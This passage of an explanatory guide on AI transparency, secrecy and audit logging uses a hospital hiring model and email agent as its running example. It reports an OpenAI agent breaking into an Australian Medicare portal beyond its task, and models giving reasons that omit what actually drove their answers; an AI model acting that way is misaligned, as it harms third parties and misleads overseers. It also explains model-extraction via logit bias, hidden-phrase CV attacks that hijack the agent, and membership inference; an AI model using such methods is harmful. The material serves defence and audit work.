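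Causes can also occur together. A new certificate may come into use in the same month that somebody falsifies records, so before closing the investigation, the employer should check that the explanation it has found accounts for the whole fall. If the new certificate appears on only a third of the wrongly rejected applications, something else is affecting the rest.

The right response depends on the cause. Restoring last month's model won't help with drift, because its training data doesn't include the new certificate either. It helps with poisoning only if that model predates the false records, so the employer needs to keep several old versions and the data that trained each one. The employer should also keep the poisoned model as evidence. During the investigation, recruiters can read the nurses' applications themselves, which protects the nurses whatever the cause.

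## When does transparency help defenders, and when does it help attackers?

The employer's screening model often misses text in the right-hand column of résumés, so the employer has to decide whom to tell. Telling recruiters would let them read that column themselves, but applicants who found out could use it to hide information from the model.

Transparency means telling users and others what a system is, how its developer made it and how far to rely on it. The employer is being transparent when it says that its model labels 94% of applications correctly. Explainability means showing how a particular output came about, for example by telling a nurse that the model rejected her because it found no licence number.

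Disclosing a model's limits and explaining its outputs can both help with safety and security. A recruiter who uses a model to label applicants can tell when not to rely on it if they know its limits, and a company buying the system can learn which risks remain. For example, OWASP suggests warning users that an agent could be manipulated if it reads untrusted data, and advising them to give it only the permissions its task needs. An explanation can show the recruiter that the model's reasoning was too simple or wrong. It can also help a security assessor find a backdoor, which may be present if, for example, a certificate that nobody has heard of decides an applicant's label.

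### OWASP's controls for openness and for secrecy

OWASP's AI TRANSPARENCY control covers how the model works in broad terms, how its developer trained it, the type and source of the data, the model's expected accuracy and robustness, and any remaining risks. In its simplest form, it means telling people that they are dealing with an AI model.

Another control, DISCRETE, is to minimise access to technical details that could help attackers. OWASP recommends treating such details as an asset to protect, thinking about attackers before publishing technical articles, and keeping technical details out of the model's output. It acknowledges that the two controls conflict and says to weigh them against each other, but it doesn't say which details to disclose and which to withhold.

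A third control, OBSCURE CONFIDENCE, deals with the scores a model attaches to its answers. Suppose the web form showed each applicant an exact score, and the cut-off for an interview was 70. A dishonest applicant could upload a CV that scores 61.2, add a hidden phrase, see the score rise to 61.9, keep the phrase and try another. If the form shows only "reject", he can't tell that the first phrase helped. OWASP AI Exchange suggests rounding scores, replacing them with broad ranges or leaving them out. Where users need the score, as in medical decision support, it allows showing it but recommends giving no more detail than necessary.

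Hiding a model's confidence scores only slows an attacker down. OWASP AI Exchange warns that the attacker can still estimate them by making small changes to an input and watching when the predicted label changes.

### Ten items and four audiences

The employer can settle most of the conflict by deciding who needs each piece of information. Suppose it also licenses its screening system to other hospitals, so it has customers as well as candidates. It might sort ten items as follows, with each audience also seeing everything that the earlier ones see in general form.

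| Information | Widest audience | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| That a model scores applications and an agent writes the emails | Candidates | They can't question a decision by a system they don't know about |
| The main reason for a rejection | The candidate concerned | She can correct a mistake, but other people have no right to read about her |
| Error rates, overall and by group | Customers | They have to decide how much checking the system needs |
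| Types and sources of training data | Customers | A model trained on one hospital's hires may not suit another |
| Remaining risks, such as a CV that hijacks the agent | Customers | They set the agent's permissions |
| Exact scores and the cut-off | Auditors | Scores help applicants tune a CV to the model |
| The system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions | Auditors | It shows an attacker what he has to override |
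| The hiring records used for training | Auditors, under supervision | They contain personal data |
| The protected test cases | Nobody outside | Anyone who trained a model on them could inflate its score, and an auditor can bring other cases |
| Passwords and signing keys | Nobody outside | They give access, and knowing them helps nobody judge the system |

Some of these choices are debatable. Data protection law may give a candidate a right to her own score, and publishing error rates would help candidates more than attackers. An applicant may get the agent to repeat its system prompt, so the employer should expect the prompt to leak and leave out anything that would be dangerous in public, such as a password.

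### How outputs reveal a model's insides

A company that keeps its documents secret can still reveal technical details through its product. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered part of several OpenAI models by sending ordinary paid requests (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

A language model turns its input into a list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The length of the list is the model's width. If W is the last layer's table of weights and g(p) is the list for a prompt p, then

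> scores = W × g(p)

The attack works because the vocabulary is much larger than the width. Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four words. One prompt gives the scores (1, 0, 2, 1), another gives (0, 1, 1, 3), and a third gives (2, 1, 5, 5), which is twice the first plus the second. Every further prompt will also give some combination of the first two, so an attacker who sees only the scores can conclude that the width is 2. For a model with a width of 2,048, the attacker needs slightly more than 2,048 prompts. With a little more algebra, the attacker can also recover W from the same scores, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

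OpenAI showed customers the probabilities of only the five most likely words, not the scores for every word. It also let them raise or lower the chance of chosen words, a setting called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues used this setting to push four words at a time into the top five and compared them with a fifth word that stayed there. They repeated this through the vocabulary.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that extracted the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for as little as $200 for one version, but did not publish it at OpenAI's request. They estimated that extracting that model's last layer would cost about $2,000 more, and did not do so. OpenAI confirmed that their numbers were right.

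The attack recovers one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover deeper layers and no immediate practical use for the one they had. But the attack used a convenient setting to obtain the kind of detail that OpenAI had deliberately left out of its technical report on GPT-4.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The possible defences also make the interfaces less useful to honest customers. The simplest is to remove logit bias, which developers use to control what a model writes. Refusing requests that combine logit bias with probabilities would make the attack about ten times more expensive but wouldn't stop it, because a slower version works without probabilities.

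### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can acquire a model's abilities without its weights by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation. Developers use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but most forbid competitors from distilling those models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a per-account limit might not have caught them. The Decoder reported in *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* that a single campaign had sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 requests.

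American security agencies made broader accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes how they spread requests across cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection. China has rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The American developers accusing Chinese firms also have a commercial interest, and Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people accuse these developers of training on other people's work without permission.

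Developers have to show paying customers a model's answers, but they can hide the reasoning the model writes before it answers. OpenAI hides this reasoning, and its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract it that began in early July 2026. The operators manipulated their conversations with the models so that the hidden reasoning appeared in the output, without breaking any encryption or entering a database.

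*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that attacks to extract a model's reasoning succeeded in 54.0% of OpenAI's own tests on GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker who adapts to the new defence may do better. The defence also can't stop companies from buying logs of other people's legitimate conversations with the models, which Tom's Hardware reports they do.

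An employer whose agent runs on a model with hidden reasoning can't read the full reasoning behind a strange email, even though the employer has no wish to copy the model.

### What explanations reveal about people

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tests whether explanations help with membership inference, an attack that reveals whose records were in the training data. The explanations it studies list how strongly each feature influenced the label. A model is usually more certain about records it was trained on, so small changes to those records hardly affect its answer and all the influences are small. For a record outside the training data, some influences tend to be large. The attack measures how much the influences vary and guesses that a record with little variation was in the training data.

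Half of the test records were in the training data, so randomly guessing whether a record was included would be right 50% of the time. The attack clearly beat this on shopping records and Texas hospital stays, but not on census records or a set of diabetic patients. Overfitting explains much of the difference. The shopping model classified 100% of its training records correctly but only 75% of new ones, while the census model scored 85% on both. An employer can therefore reduce how much its model reveals about the training records by preventing overfitting. Other factors also matter, since the attack failed on image models that overfitted badly.

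Shokri and colleagues also found that an explanation gave no extra help to an attacker who already knew the model's error on each record. Explanations helped most when the attacker had little other information.

Explanations that cite past cases are far more dangerous. If the employer told a rejected nurse that she resembled three earlier applicants and showed her their records, it would disclose training data. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost the entire training set for some kinds of data by asking for many such explanations. People from minorities were at high risk, because unusual records have more influence on a model and so appear in more explanations.

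Later studies have found other leaks. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes work in which attackers inferred people's race and gender from explanations. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, reviewed 25 studies and concluded that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would have altered the result, illustrate the dilemma. "You would have got an interview with one more year's experience" is probably the most useful thing a rejected candidate can hear, but it also shows an attacker exactly where the model's cutoff is. In one of the reviewed studies, 1,000 such queries were enough to build a copy that agreed with an income-prediction model about 93% of the time.

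Turning explanations off doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can train a copy of the model and explain that instead. An explanation can also leak after the employer sends it. Attackers have reconstructed private information from reports made for other people, so the employer should protect a nurse's explanation as carefully as her CV.

Unlike the operator of a public prediction service, an employer can limit how many explanations its hiring system gives without harming honest candidates, because they need only one per application.

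### Is secrecy a good defence?

Security engineers have distrusted secrecy since the nineteenth century, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Shokri and colleagues apply the same principle when they assume that an attacker knows a model's design. Hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, and it keeps away people who might have reported it.

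Carlini and colleagues defend publishing their attack on the grounds that the vulnerability existed whether or not they reported it, and that Finlayson and colleagues found it at about the same time. Before publishing, Carlini's group still gave the affected companies time to put defences in place.

Finlayson and colleagues go further in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), arguing that the benefits of such leaks outweigh the harm to providers. The leaked numbers work as a signature of the model, so a customer can notice when a provider has quietly replaced or updated it. That would help the employer, whose agent could start writing different emails after an unannounced update. It would help the employer more if the provider announced its updates.

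Secrecy does have some value, though. OWASP AI Exchange estimates that evasion takes thousands of queries when the attacker knows nothing about the model, and roughly a tenth as many with full knowledge of it. At one query a minute, 10,000 queries take about seven days and 1,000 take about 17 hours, so secrecy gives defenders more time to notice the attack. But an attacker who can practise on a similar model may not need to query the target at all.

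Kerckhoffs's argument also depends on the defender having a key to change. A cipher's owner can replace a leaked key the same day, but if applicants learn which phrases fool the screening model, the employer may have to retrain it, which takes weeks and may not work. This is a good reason to delay publishing a specific weakness until there is a fix, but not to hide the model's error rate.

The employer can check whether each control would still work if every applicant had read about it. The rule that the mail service writes only to the applicant whose file is open would work just as well. A filter that looks for twelve suspicious phrases would stop working, because applicants would use other phrases. The employer can describe the rule to anyone and keep the list of phrases secret, as long as its security doesn't depend on the list.

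### Component lists, provenance and signatures

Some disclosures are themselves security controls. The Provenance control (SR-04) in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue requires an organisation to document, monitor and maintain a valid record of where its systems, components and associated data came from. NIST doesn't include it in the low, moderate or high baseline, so the employer would have to add it.

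A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. An AI bill of materials adds the model and its version, the data sets used to build it, and often its licence and test results. If researchers announce that somebody has poisoned a public data set, an organisation can search its list to check within minutes whether its model used that data. Without a list, it would have to ask each supplier and wait.

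Two common formats for such lists already cover AI. CycloneDX added machine learning models in 2023, and SPDX added AI systems and data sets in 2024. But suppliers may not fill them in. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company built its training data, and a list with "undisclosed" under training data can't help anyone search for a poisoned source. A list can also be wrong, since the supplier usually writes it.

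Model signing lets a customer check where a model file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. It works in four steps:

1. The developer computes a fingerprint of every file in the model.
2. It puts the fingerprints in a list and signs the list with a secret key.
3. The customer downloads the model, the list and the signature, and checks the signature against the developer's published identity.
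4. The customer computes the fingerprints again and compares them with the list.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of its model-signing software in April 2025, but signing remains voluntary.

A valid signature, like a matching fingerprint, doesn't show that the model is sound, because a developer may unknowingly sign a poisoned one. Signing also doesn't help a customer who rents a model over the internet and never receives the files. The employer can sign its own screening model and check the signature each time the server loads it, but it has to trust the supplier of the agent's language model.

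### What the law requires companies to disclose

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply clear instructions that cover, among other things:

- who the provider is and what the system is for;
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that deployers can expect, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them;
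- circumstances in which normal use or foreseeable misuse could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people, and information about the training and test data;
- the measures for human oversight, and how to collect and read the system's logs.

The second item limits how much a provider can hide under a control like DISCRETE. If the employer knows that hidden text fools its model, it must tell the hospitals that license the system. It can describe the weakness without disclosing the phrases that exploit it.

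Article 13 helps deployers but gives candidates no rights directly. Candidates' rights come from other articles, including one that requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. An employer could therefore write excellent instructions for recruiters but tell a rejected nurse only that a model was involved.

The rules for developers of the most capable models go further towards publication, but they allow redactions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose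 AI similarly lets developers publish a summary and remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, while the AI Office receives the fuller documents.

These compromises are sensible where the missing text would help an attacker. They are harder to justify for trade secrets, whose disclosure may hurt only the developer's profits. The developer also decides what to cut, and readers can't tell whether a missing detail was dangerous or just embarrassing. Because the developer must keep the full text, an investigator may at least be able to compare the two versions later.

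### Do explanations stop people from trusting a model too much?

OWASP says that explanations can prevent over-reliance in some cases. But explanations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In experiments, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*) found that people accepted more of an AI system's recommendations when these came with explanations, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

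Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had better results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five studies, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to solve mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. When checking took nearly as much effort, people were more likely to simply accept the AI's answer.

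This suggests that the employer should show its recruiters explanations that are easier to check than the CV itself. A recruiter who reads "No nursing licence found" can look at the CV and see the licence in the right-hand column. A chart of how forty word choices affected the score is harder to check than the CV, so a busy recruiter will probably accept it after a glance.

### Does a model's stated reasoning show why it acted?

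The employer's agent can explain itself in fluent English, but its explanations may not be true. OWASP AI Exchange cautions that a chain of thought is output like any other and isn't guaranteed to reflect the model's internal computation.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons for their choice without mentioning the pattern.

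Models trained to reason at length were not much more likely to disclose what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answer to questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

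A chain of thought can still be useful evidence, as it was for the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. If a monitor finds a plan to break in, that is good reason to raise the alarm, but finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

A hijacked agent is the worst case because the attacker can influence its explanation as well as its action. An attacker could use a cover letter to instruct the agent to book an interview and give "strong clinical experience" as the reason. The recruiter should therefore check the reason against the CV, and the approval screen should show which documents the agent read before it proposed the interview.

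## How does traceability support accountability, and where does it fall short?

Traceability means having records good enough to reconstruct what happened and who or what did it. Accountability means being answerable for a system's behaviour and able to demonstrate the measures taken. The employer should keep a record of what the recruiter saw before he approved a rejection, because the nurse may ask about the decision months later. The employer can't explain the decision without records, but it can still refuse to explain it even if its records are perfect.

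### Two meanings of accountability

In security, accountability has long meant that an organisation can tell who did what on its systems. NIST's glossary describes it as the goal that requires the "actions of an entity to be traced uniquely to that entity", where the entity can be a person, a program or a machine. According to the glossary, tracing supports deterrence, intrusion detection, recovery, legal action and non-repudiation, which means that people can't credibly deny what they did. A mail server meets this definition if its log records which account sent each message.

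In AI policy, accountability means answering for outcomes. The OECD's AI principles hold the people and organisations that build or run AI systems accountable for the systems' proper functioning, according to their roles. An employer is accountable in this sense if it has to explain a wrongful rejection, correct it and accept the consequences.

The two meanings overlap, because tracing people's actions was a means of making them answer for what they did. NIST's glossary also includes an older definition, under which a person entrusted with equipment or cryptographic keys is "answerable to proper authority" for losing or misusing them. Iteris' *Glossary of Security Categories* says that NIST's Audit and Accountability family of controls traces users' actions so that an organisation can hold those users accountable.

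OWASP says accountability means being able to demonstrate the measures an organisation has taken and the processes that led to them. It adds that operational traceability is important for detecting, reconstructing and responding to incidents. The employer would therefore need its impact assessment and test results as well as its logs.

The difference causes trouble when a policy requires only that "the system must be accountable". The security team may switch on logging and report that it has finished, while the policy team is still waiting for a complaints procedure.

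### Reconstructing a rejection

Suppose a nurse applies on 2 March and receives a rejection on 4 March. In May she complains that she met every requirement. By then the employer has updated the screening model, changed the agent's prompt and rewritten its hiring guide, so running her CV through today's system won't show what happened in March. The employer needs these records instead:

| Record | What it can settle |
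|---|---|
| Her original file, and the text the extractor took from it | Whether the model received everything she wrote |
| Versions of the extractor, model, cut-off and prompt | Which system made the decision |
| Documents the agent retrieved, such as the hiring guide | Whether the agent used an outdated rule or invented one |
| The score, the label and the email | What the system decided and what it told her |
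| Permissions in force, and each request allowed or refused | Whether the agent had the right to send a rejection |
| The reviewer, the time and what his screen displayed | Who approved the email, and on what information |

In this case, the extracted text lacks the right-hand column, where she listed her licence. The model scored her at 52, below the cut-off of 70, and the agent wrote that it had found no licence. A recruiter approved the email after four seconds and missed the error. When the employer restores the missing column and reruns the March version of the model, she scores 78, which shows that the extractor caused the error.

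The screening model always gives the same score for the same text, but the agent's language model may write a different email each time. OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends recording the output with the input and the processing context, such as the model version and settings. A signed copy of the email alone would prove little about how the agent came to write it.

OWASP AI Exchange advises logging the identifier and fingerprint of each retrieved passage rather than its text, because a log of the text could itself leak confidential data. An investigator can then tell whether a false statement came from a document or from the model, and can trace a hidden instruction to whoever added the document. This works only if the employer also keeps old versions of its documents, because the text can't be recovered from a fingerprint.

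Three controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue cover most of this work:

| Control | What it requires | Use in the nurse's case |
|---|---|---|
| AU-02 Event Logging | The organisation chooses which events to log and explains why they are enough for a later investigation | The system records the extraction, score, permission check, approval and email |
| AU-06 Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting | Staff regularly review the records for inappropriate or unusual activity and report what they find | Someone notices that the text extracted from nurses' CVs has become shorter |
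| SA-08(22) Accountability and Traceability | The system can trace security-relevant actions to the entity behind them | The email leads to the agent, and from the agent to the recruiter |

AU-02 lets the organisation choose which events to log, so an employer could log every password attempt but no scores. AU-06 might have helped the nurse before she complained. If somebody had reviewed the extractor's records in February, the employer could have repaired the extractor before she applied.

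Reconstructing the decision still doesn't give the applicant an interview. Someone must have a duty to hear her complaint, and someone must have the authority to reopen the decision. If the employer has already filled the post, it has to decide what it owes her. Traceability supplies the evidence for these decisions, but it doesn't ensure that the employer has a complaints procedure.

### From an agent back to a person

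Suppose five recruiters use the same agent, and the mail server's log records only "hr-agent" as the sender of the nurse's rejection. The employer can't tell which recruiter was responsible. myctrl.tools' *Accountability And Traceability*, a copy of NIST's text for SA-08(22), says that tracing should lead to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken", so the agent's name isn't enough.

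An internet standard for exchanging access tokens, RFC 8693, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If an agent impersonates a recruiter, the mail service sees only the recruiter, and its log attributes everything the agent does to him. With delegation, the token names the recruiter as the person the agent acts for and the agent as the one acting. The employer could use delegation as follows:

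1. A recruiter signs in and tells the agent to process a batch of applications.
2. An identity service gives the agent a token that names him, this run of the agent, the actions it may take and an expiry time.
3. If the agent passes part of the task to a second agent, it exchanges the token for one with narrower permissions, which adds the second agent to the chain.
4. The mail service checks the token, sends the email and logs the whole chain with the application number.

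OWASP AI Exchange also recommends recording which model and tools were available when the agent acted, and using a common identifier across agents so that investigators can join their logs. It says general logging guidance rarely covers this. When agents share an identity, even a detailed log can leave it unclear which agent acted, as with the OpenAI agents that shared one credential before the Hugging Face break-in.

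An agent sometimes acts without an instruction from a recruiter, such as when an applicant uploads a CV and the agent starts work automatically. The applicant triggers the action, but the agent acts for the employer. The employer should name a responsible person before the agent goes live and a replacement when that person leaves.

Tracing an action to a person can also misplace the blame. The log of the nurse's rejection shows that a recruiter approved it after four seconds, but his manager may have given him a hundred emails to check that day. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a role a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. An investigator should therefore look at the recruiter's workload and who set it, which the agent's log won't contain.

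### How a hash chain exposes editing

The employer controls its own log, so the nurse has to trust that nobody edited it after she complained. A hash chain makes editing detectable. A hash is a fingerprint of some data, and in a hash chain each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If H is the function that computes a hash, then

> h₁ = H(entry 1)
>
> h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)
>
> h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

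Suppose entry 1 records the extracted text, entry 2 records the recruiter's approval after four seconds, and entry 3 records the email. If someone later changes "four seconds" to "four minutes", the hash of entry 2 will no longer match the h₂ stored with entry 3, so anyone who checks the chain can see where it breaks.

A person who controls the whole log can get around this by changing entry 2 and then recomputing h₂, h₃ and every later hash. An ordinary computer can do this quickly, even for a year of entries, and the new chain will pass every internal check. The employer therefore has to store the latest hash somewhere that person can't reach, for example with an outside auditor. If he rewrites the log, its last hash will no longer match the auditor's copy. The hashes also won't match if the final entries are deleted, which internal checks would miss because a shortened chain is still valid.

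The more often the employer sends out the latest hash, the fewer records he can rewrite before anyone outside has a copy. The agent takes about 100 actions in an eight-hour day. If the employer sends the hash every evening, he could rewrite up to a full day's records. If he sends it every hour, he could rewrite the records of only about a dozen actions.

OWASP AI Exchange recommends signing each record and having an independent service certify the time, so that whoever holds the signing key can't backdate an entry. It also advises planning now for signatures that quantum computers can't forge if the records must stay verifiable for many years.

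None of this helps if an entry was false when the system wrote it. Tampere University's course material on logging notes that a log may protect its stored entries but still record entries that someone has already manipulated. If the agent writes its own log, an attacker who hijacks it can make it record an innocent email in place of the fraudulent one it sent, and the hash chain will preserve the false entry. The mail service should write the entry for each email instead. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends storage that the agent can't modify.

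A hash chain also can't reveal an event that the system never logged. The employer can look for missing events by comparing two independent records. If the mail server sent 2,000 of the agent's emails in a month and the agent's log contains 1,990, ten are missing from the log.

### Copilot's missing entries

In 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, had a gap of this kind. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the customer's audit log was supposed to record that Copilot had opened it. On 4 July Zack Korman, who works for the security company Pistachio, noticed that the log sometimes lacked this record. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, the log did not show the access if he asked Copilot not to link to the file it summarised.

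An employee about to join a competitor could have used this gap to read confidential files unnoticed, though Copilot would open only files his account already had permission to read. Korman found the gap by accident while trying to produce log entries to test a product, so ordinary users had probably caused gaps without knowing it. He later learned that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had reported the problem a year earlier.

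Microsoft rated the vulnerability "important" and told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test of the repaired version using a similar request, and this time the log listed the files.

Microsoft did not give the vulnerability a CVE number, which would have listed it in the public catalogue that security teams follow. According to Korman, Microsoft first said this was because customers didn't need to install anything, and later said that in such cases it only gives numbers to "critical" vulnerabilities. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to disclose the problem.

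The first reason makes sense when a fault's effects end with its repair, but this repair did not restore the missing log entries. Suppose a hospital discovers in September that somebody leaked a patient's file in June. It checks who opened the file, finds one name in the log and questions the wrong person. The hospital needs to know that its June log is unreliable, even though it has no software to update. A hash chain would not have helped, because nobody altered an entry.

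### The Medicare portal

Complete records can also go unread for weeks. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

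The agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through its public page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
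| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 or 12 August | OpenAI identifies the break-in while reviewing old runs | 53 or 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox for reports of vulnerabilities | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

Information Age reports that OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, while Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) says it was detected on 11 August.

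OpenAI kept the records that AU-02 in NIST's catalogue calls for, and they were good enough to find one break-in among what the company described as billions of runs. But it did not carry out the review in AU-06 soon enough. The Australian government's own systems failed to detect the agent, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

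Infobae reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in unexpected ways. He said this allowed OpenAI to notify the New South Wales government within 48 hours of another case of unauthorised access.

OpenAI knew about the break-in for about a month before it told the Australian government, so better monitoring would not have prevented this second delay. When it did report the break-in, it wrote to an inbox that staff checked once a day. AU-06 requires reports but lets the organisation choose who receives them, so a company could comply by telling only its own managers. The agency whose server the agent entered needs a separate right to be told about the break-in.

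OpenAI answered publicly for the incident. In October, White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon had apologised to members of parliament. But Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. The company had identified its own agent, so a lack of tracing wasn't the obstacle. Albanese described the direct effects as minor, which may also have made punishment seem unnecessary.

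The Australian government wants to make future cases easier to pursue. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the 18 recommendations the government accepted in November and its plan for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". One recommendation suggests a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm because the company didn't take reasonable steps to stop it. OpenAI had said that its models "took actions we did not intend", which would probably be a weak defence against such a charge. A company would need evidence of the steps it had taken, which is close to what OWASP means by demonstrating measures.

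The government has not yet published the full review or the exact deadline for reports. According to Head Topics, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. That seems wise, since a developer that finds evidence of an old break-in in its records could otherwise be tempted to keep quiet.

### Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides its logging duties for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer.

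| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor its operation |
| 19 | Provider | The provider keeps the automatic logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | The deployer keeps the automatic logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months |

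Other EU or national laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Logs also support other duties in Article 26, which requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

The words "under its control" matter if a hospital rents the screening system. The provider may hold the model's scores while the hospital holds the recruiters' approvals. If the contract doesn't say who keeps what, each could assume the other has the extracted text. An employer that trained its own model has both sets of duties, so this confusion could arise only between its own departments.

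Article 12 gives little detail about what a hiring system should log. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, for which the log must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of hiring systems have to work out their own list. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is meant to help. A draft went to national standards bodies for a vote in 2025, and an employer should check whether the final text has been published before requiring it in a contract.

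OWASP AI Exchange says that Article 12 expects records to be kept for several years. The article sets no retention period, and the minimum in Articles 19 and 26 is six months. Another article requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but that documentation describes the system, not each decision it made.

Employers should also check the retention settings of the logging services they buy. Under a pay-as-you-go plan, Microsoft keeps audit logs for other companies' AI applications for 180 days. Six calendar months last at least 181 days, so an employer that relied only on this service would lose each record at least a day too early.

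### Logging and data minimisation

Detailed logs can conflict with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to process only the personal data they need for their purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The nurse's record might contain her address, her employment history and an explanation for a gap in her career. A log detailed enough to reconstruct every decision from would contain such information about every applicant, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

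The GDPR also has an accountability principle, which requires an organisation to follow the regulation's other principles and to be able to demonstrate that it does. An employer may therefore need to document that it deletes records.

More detailed logs can also create legal risks. Office 365 IT Pros discusses a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a log shows Copilot opened a file, even briefly, while searching for an answer, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file.

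The employer can reduce the conflict by separating the event log from the documents. The log would contain the application number, the versions, the score, the reviewer and a hash of the CV, while the CV itself would be in a separate store with stricter access. OWASP AI Exchange suggests recording hashes or summaries of the details an agent passes to its tools. Control AU-03(03) in NIST's catalogue limits the personal information in audit records to elements the organisation has identified in advance.

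This separation also lets the employer delete an applicant's CV without breaking the hash chain. Deleting a CV from a chained entry would break the chain, but an entry that contains only the CV's hash doesn't change when the employer deletes the document. A hash alone doesn't protect short data such as a telephone number, because an attacker could hash every possible number and find the one that matches. The employer should therefore add a long random value to the number before hashing it, and delete that value along with the number.

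Once the CV is deleted, though, the employer can prove that it received a particular file on 2 March but can't show that the extractor skipped a column. No storage design avoids this loss. The employer has to choose a date by which most complaints will have arrived and keep the documents until then. If the nurse complains before that date, the employer should exempt her records from deletion, which the GDPR permits when an organisation needs data for a legal claim.

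Required retention periods differ by jurisdiction. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. An employer that hires in both Europe and California may need different deletion dates for applicants in each place.

### Audits

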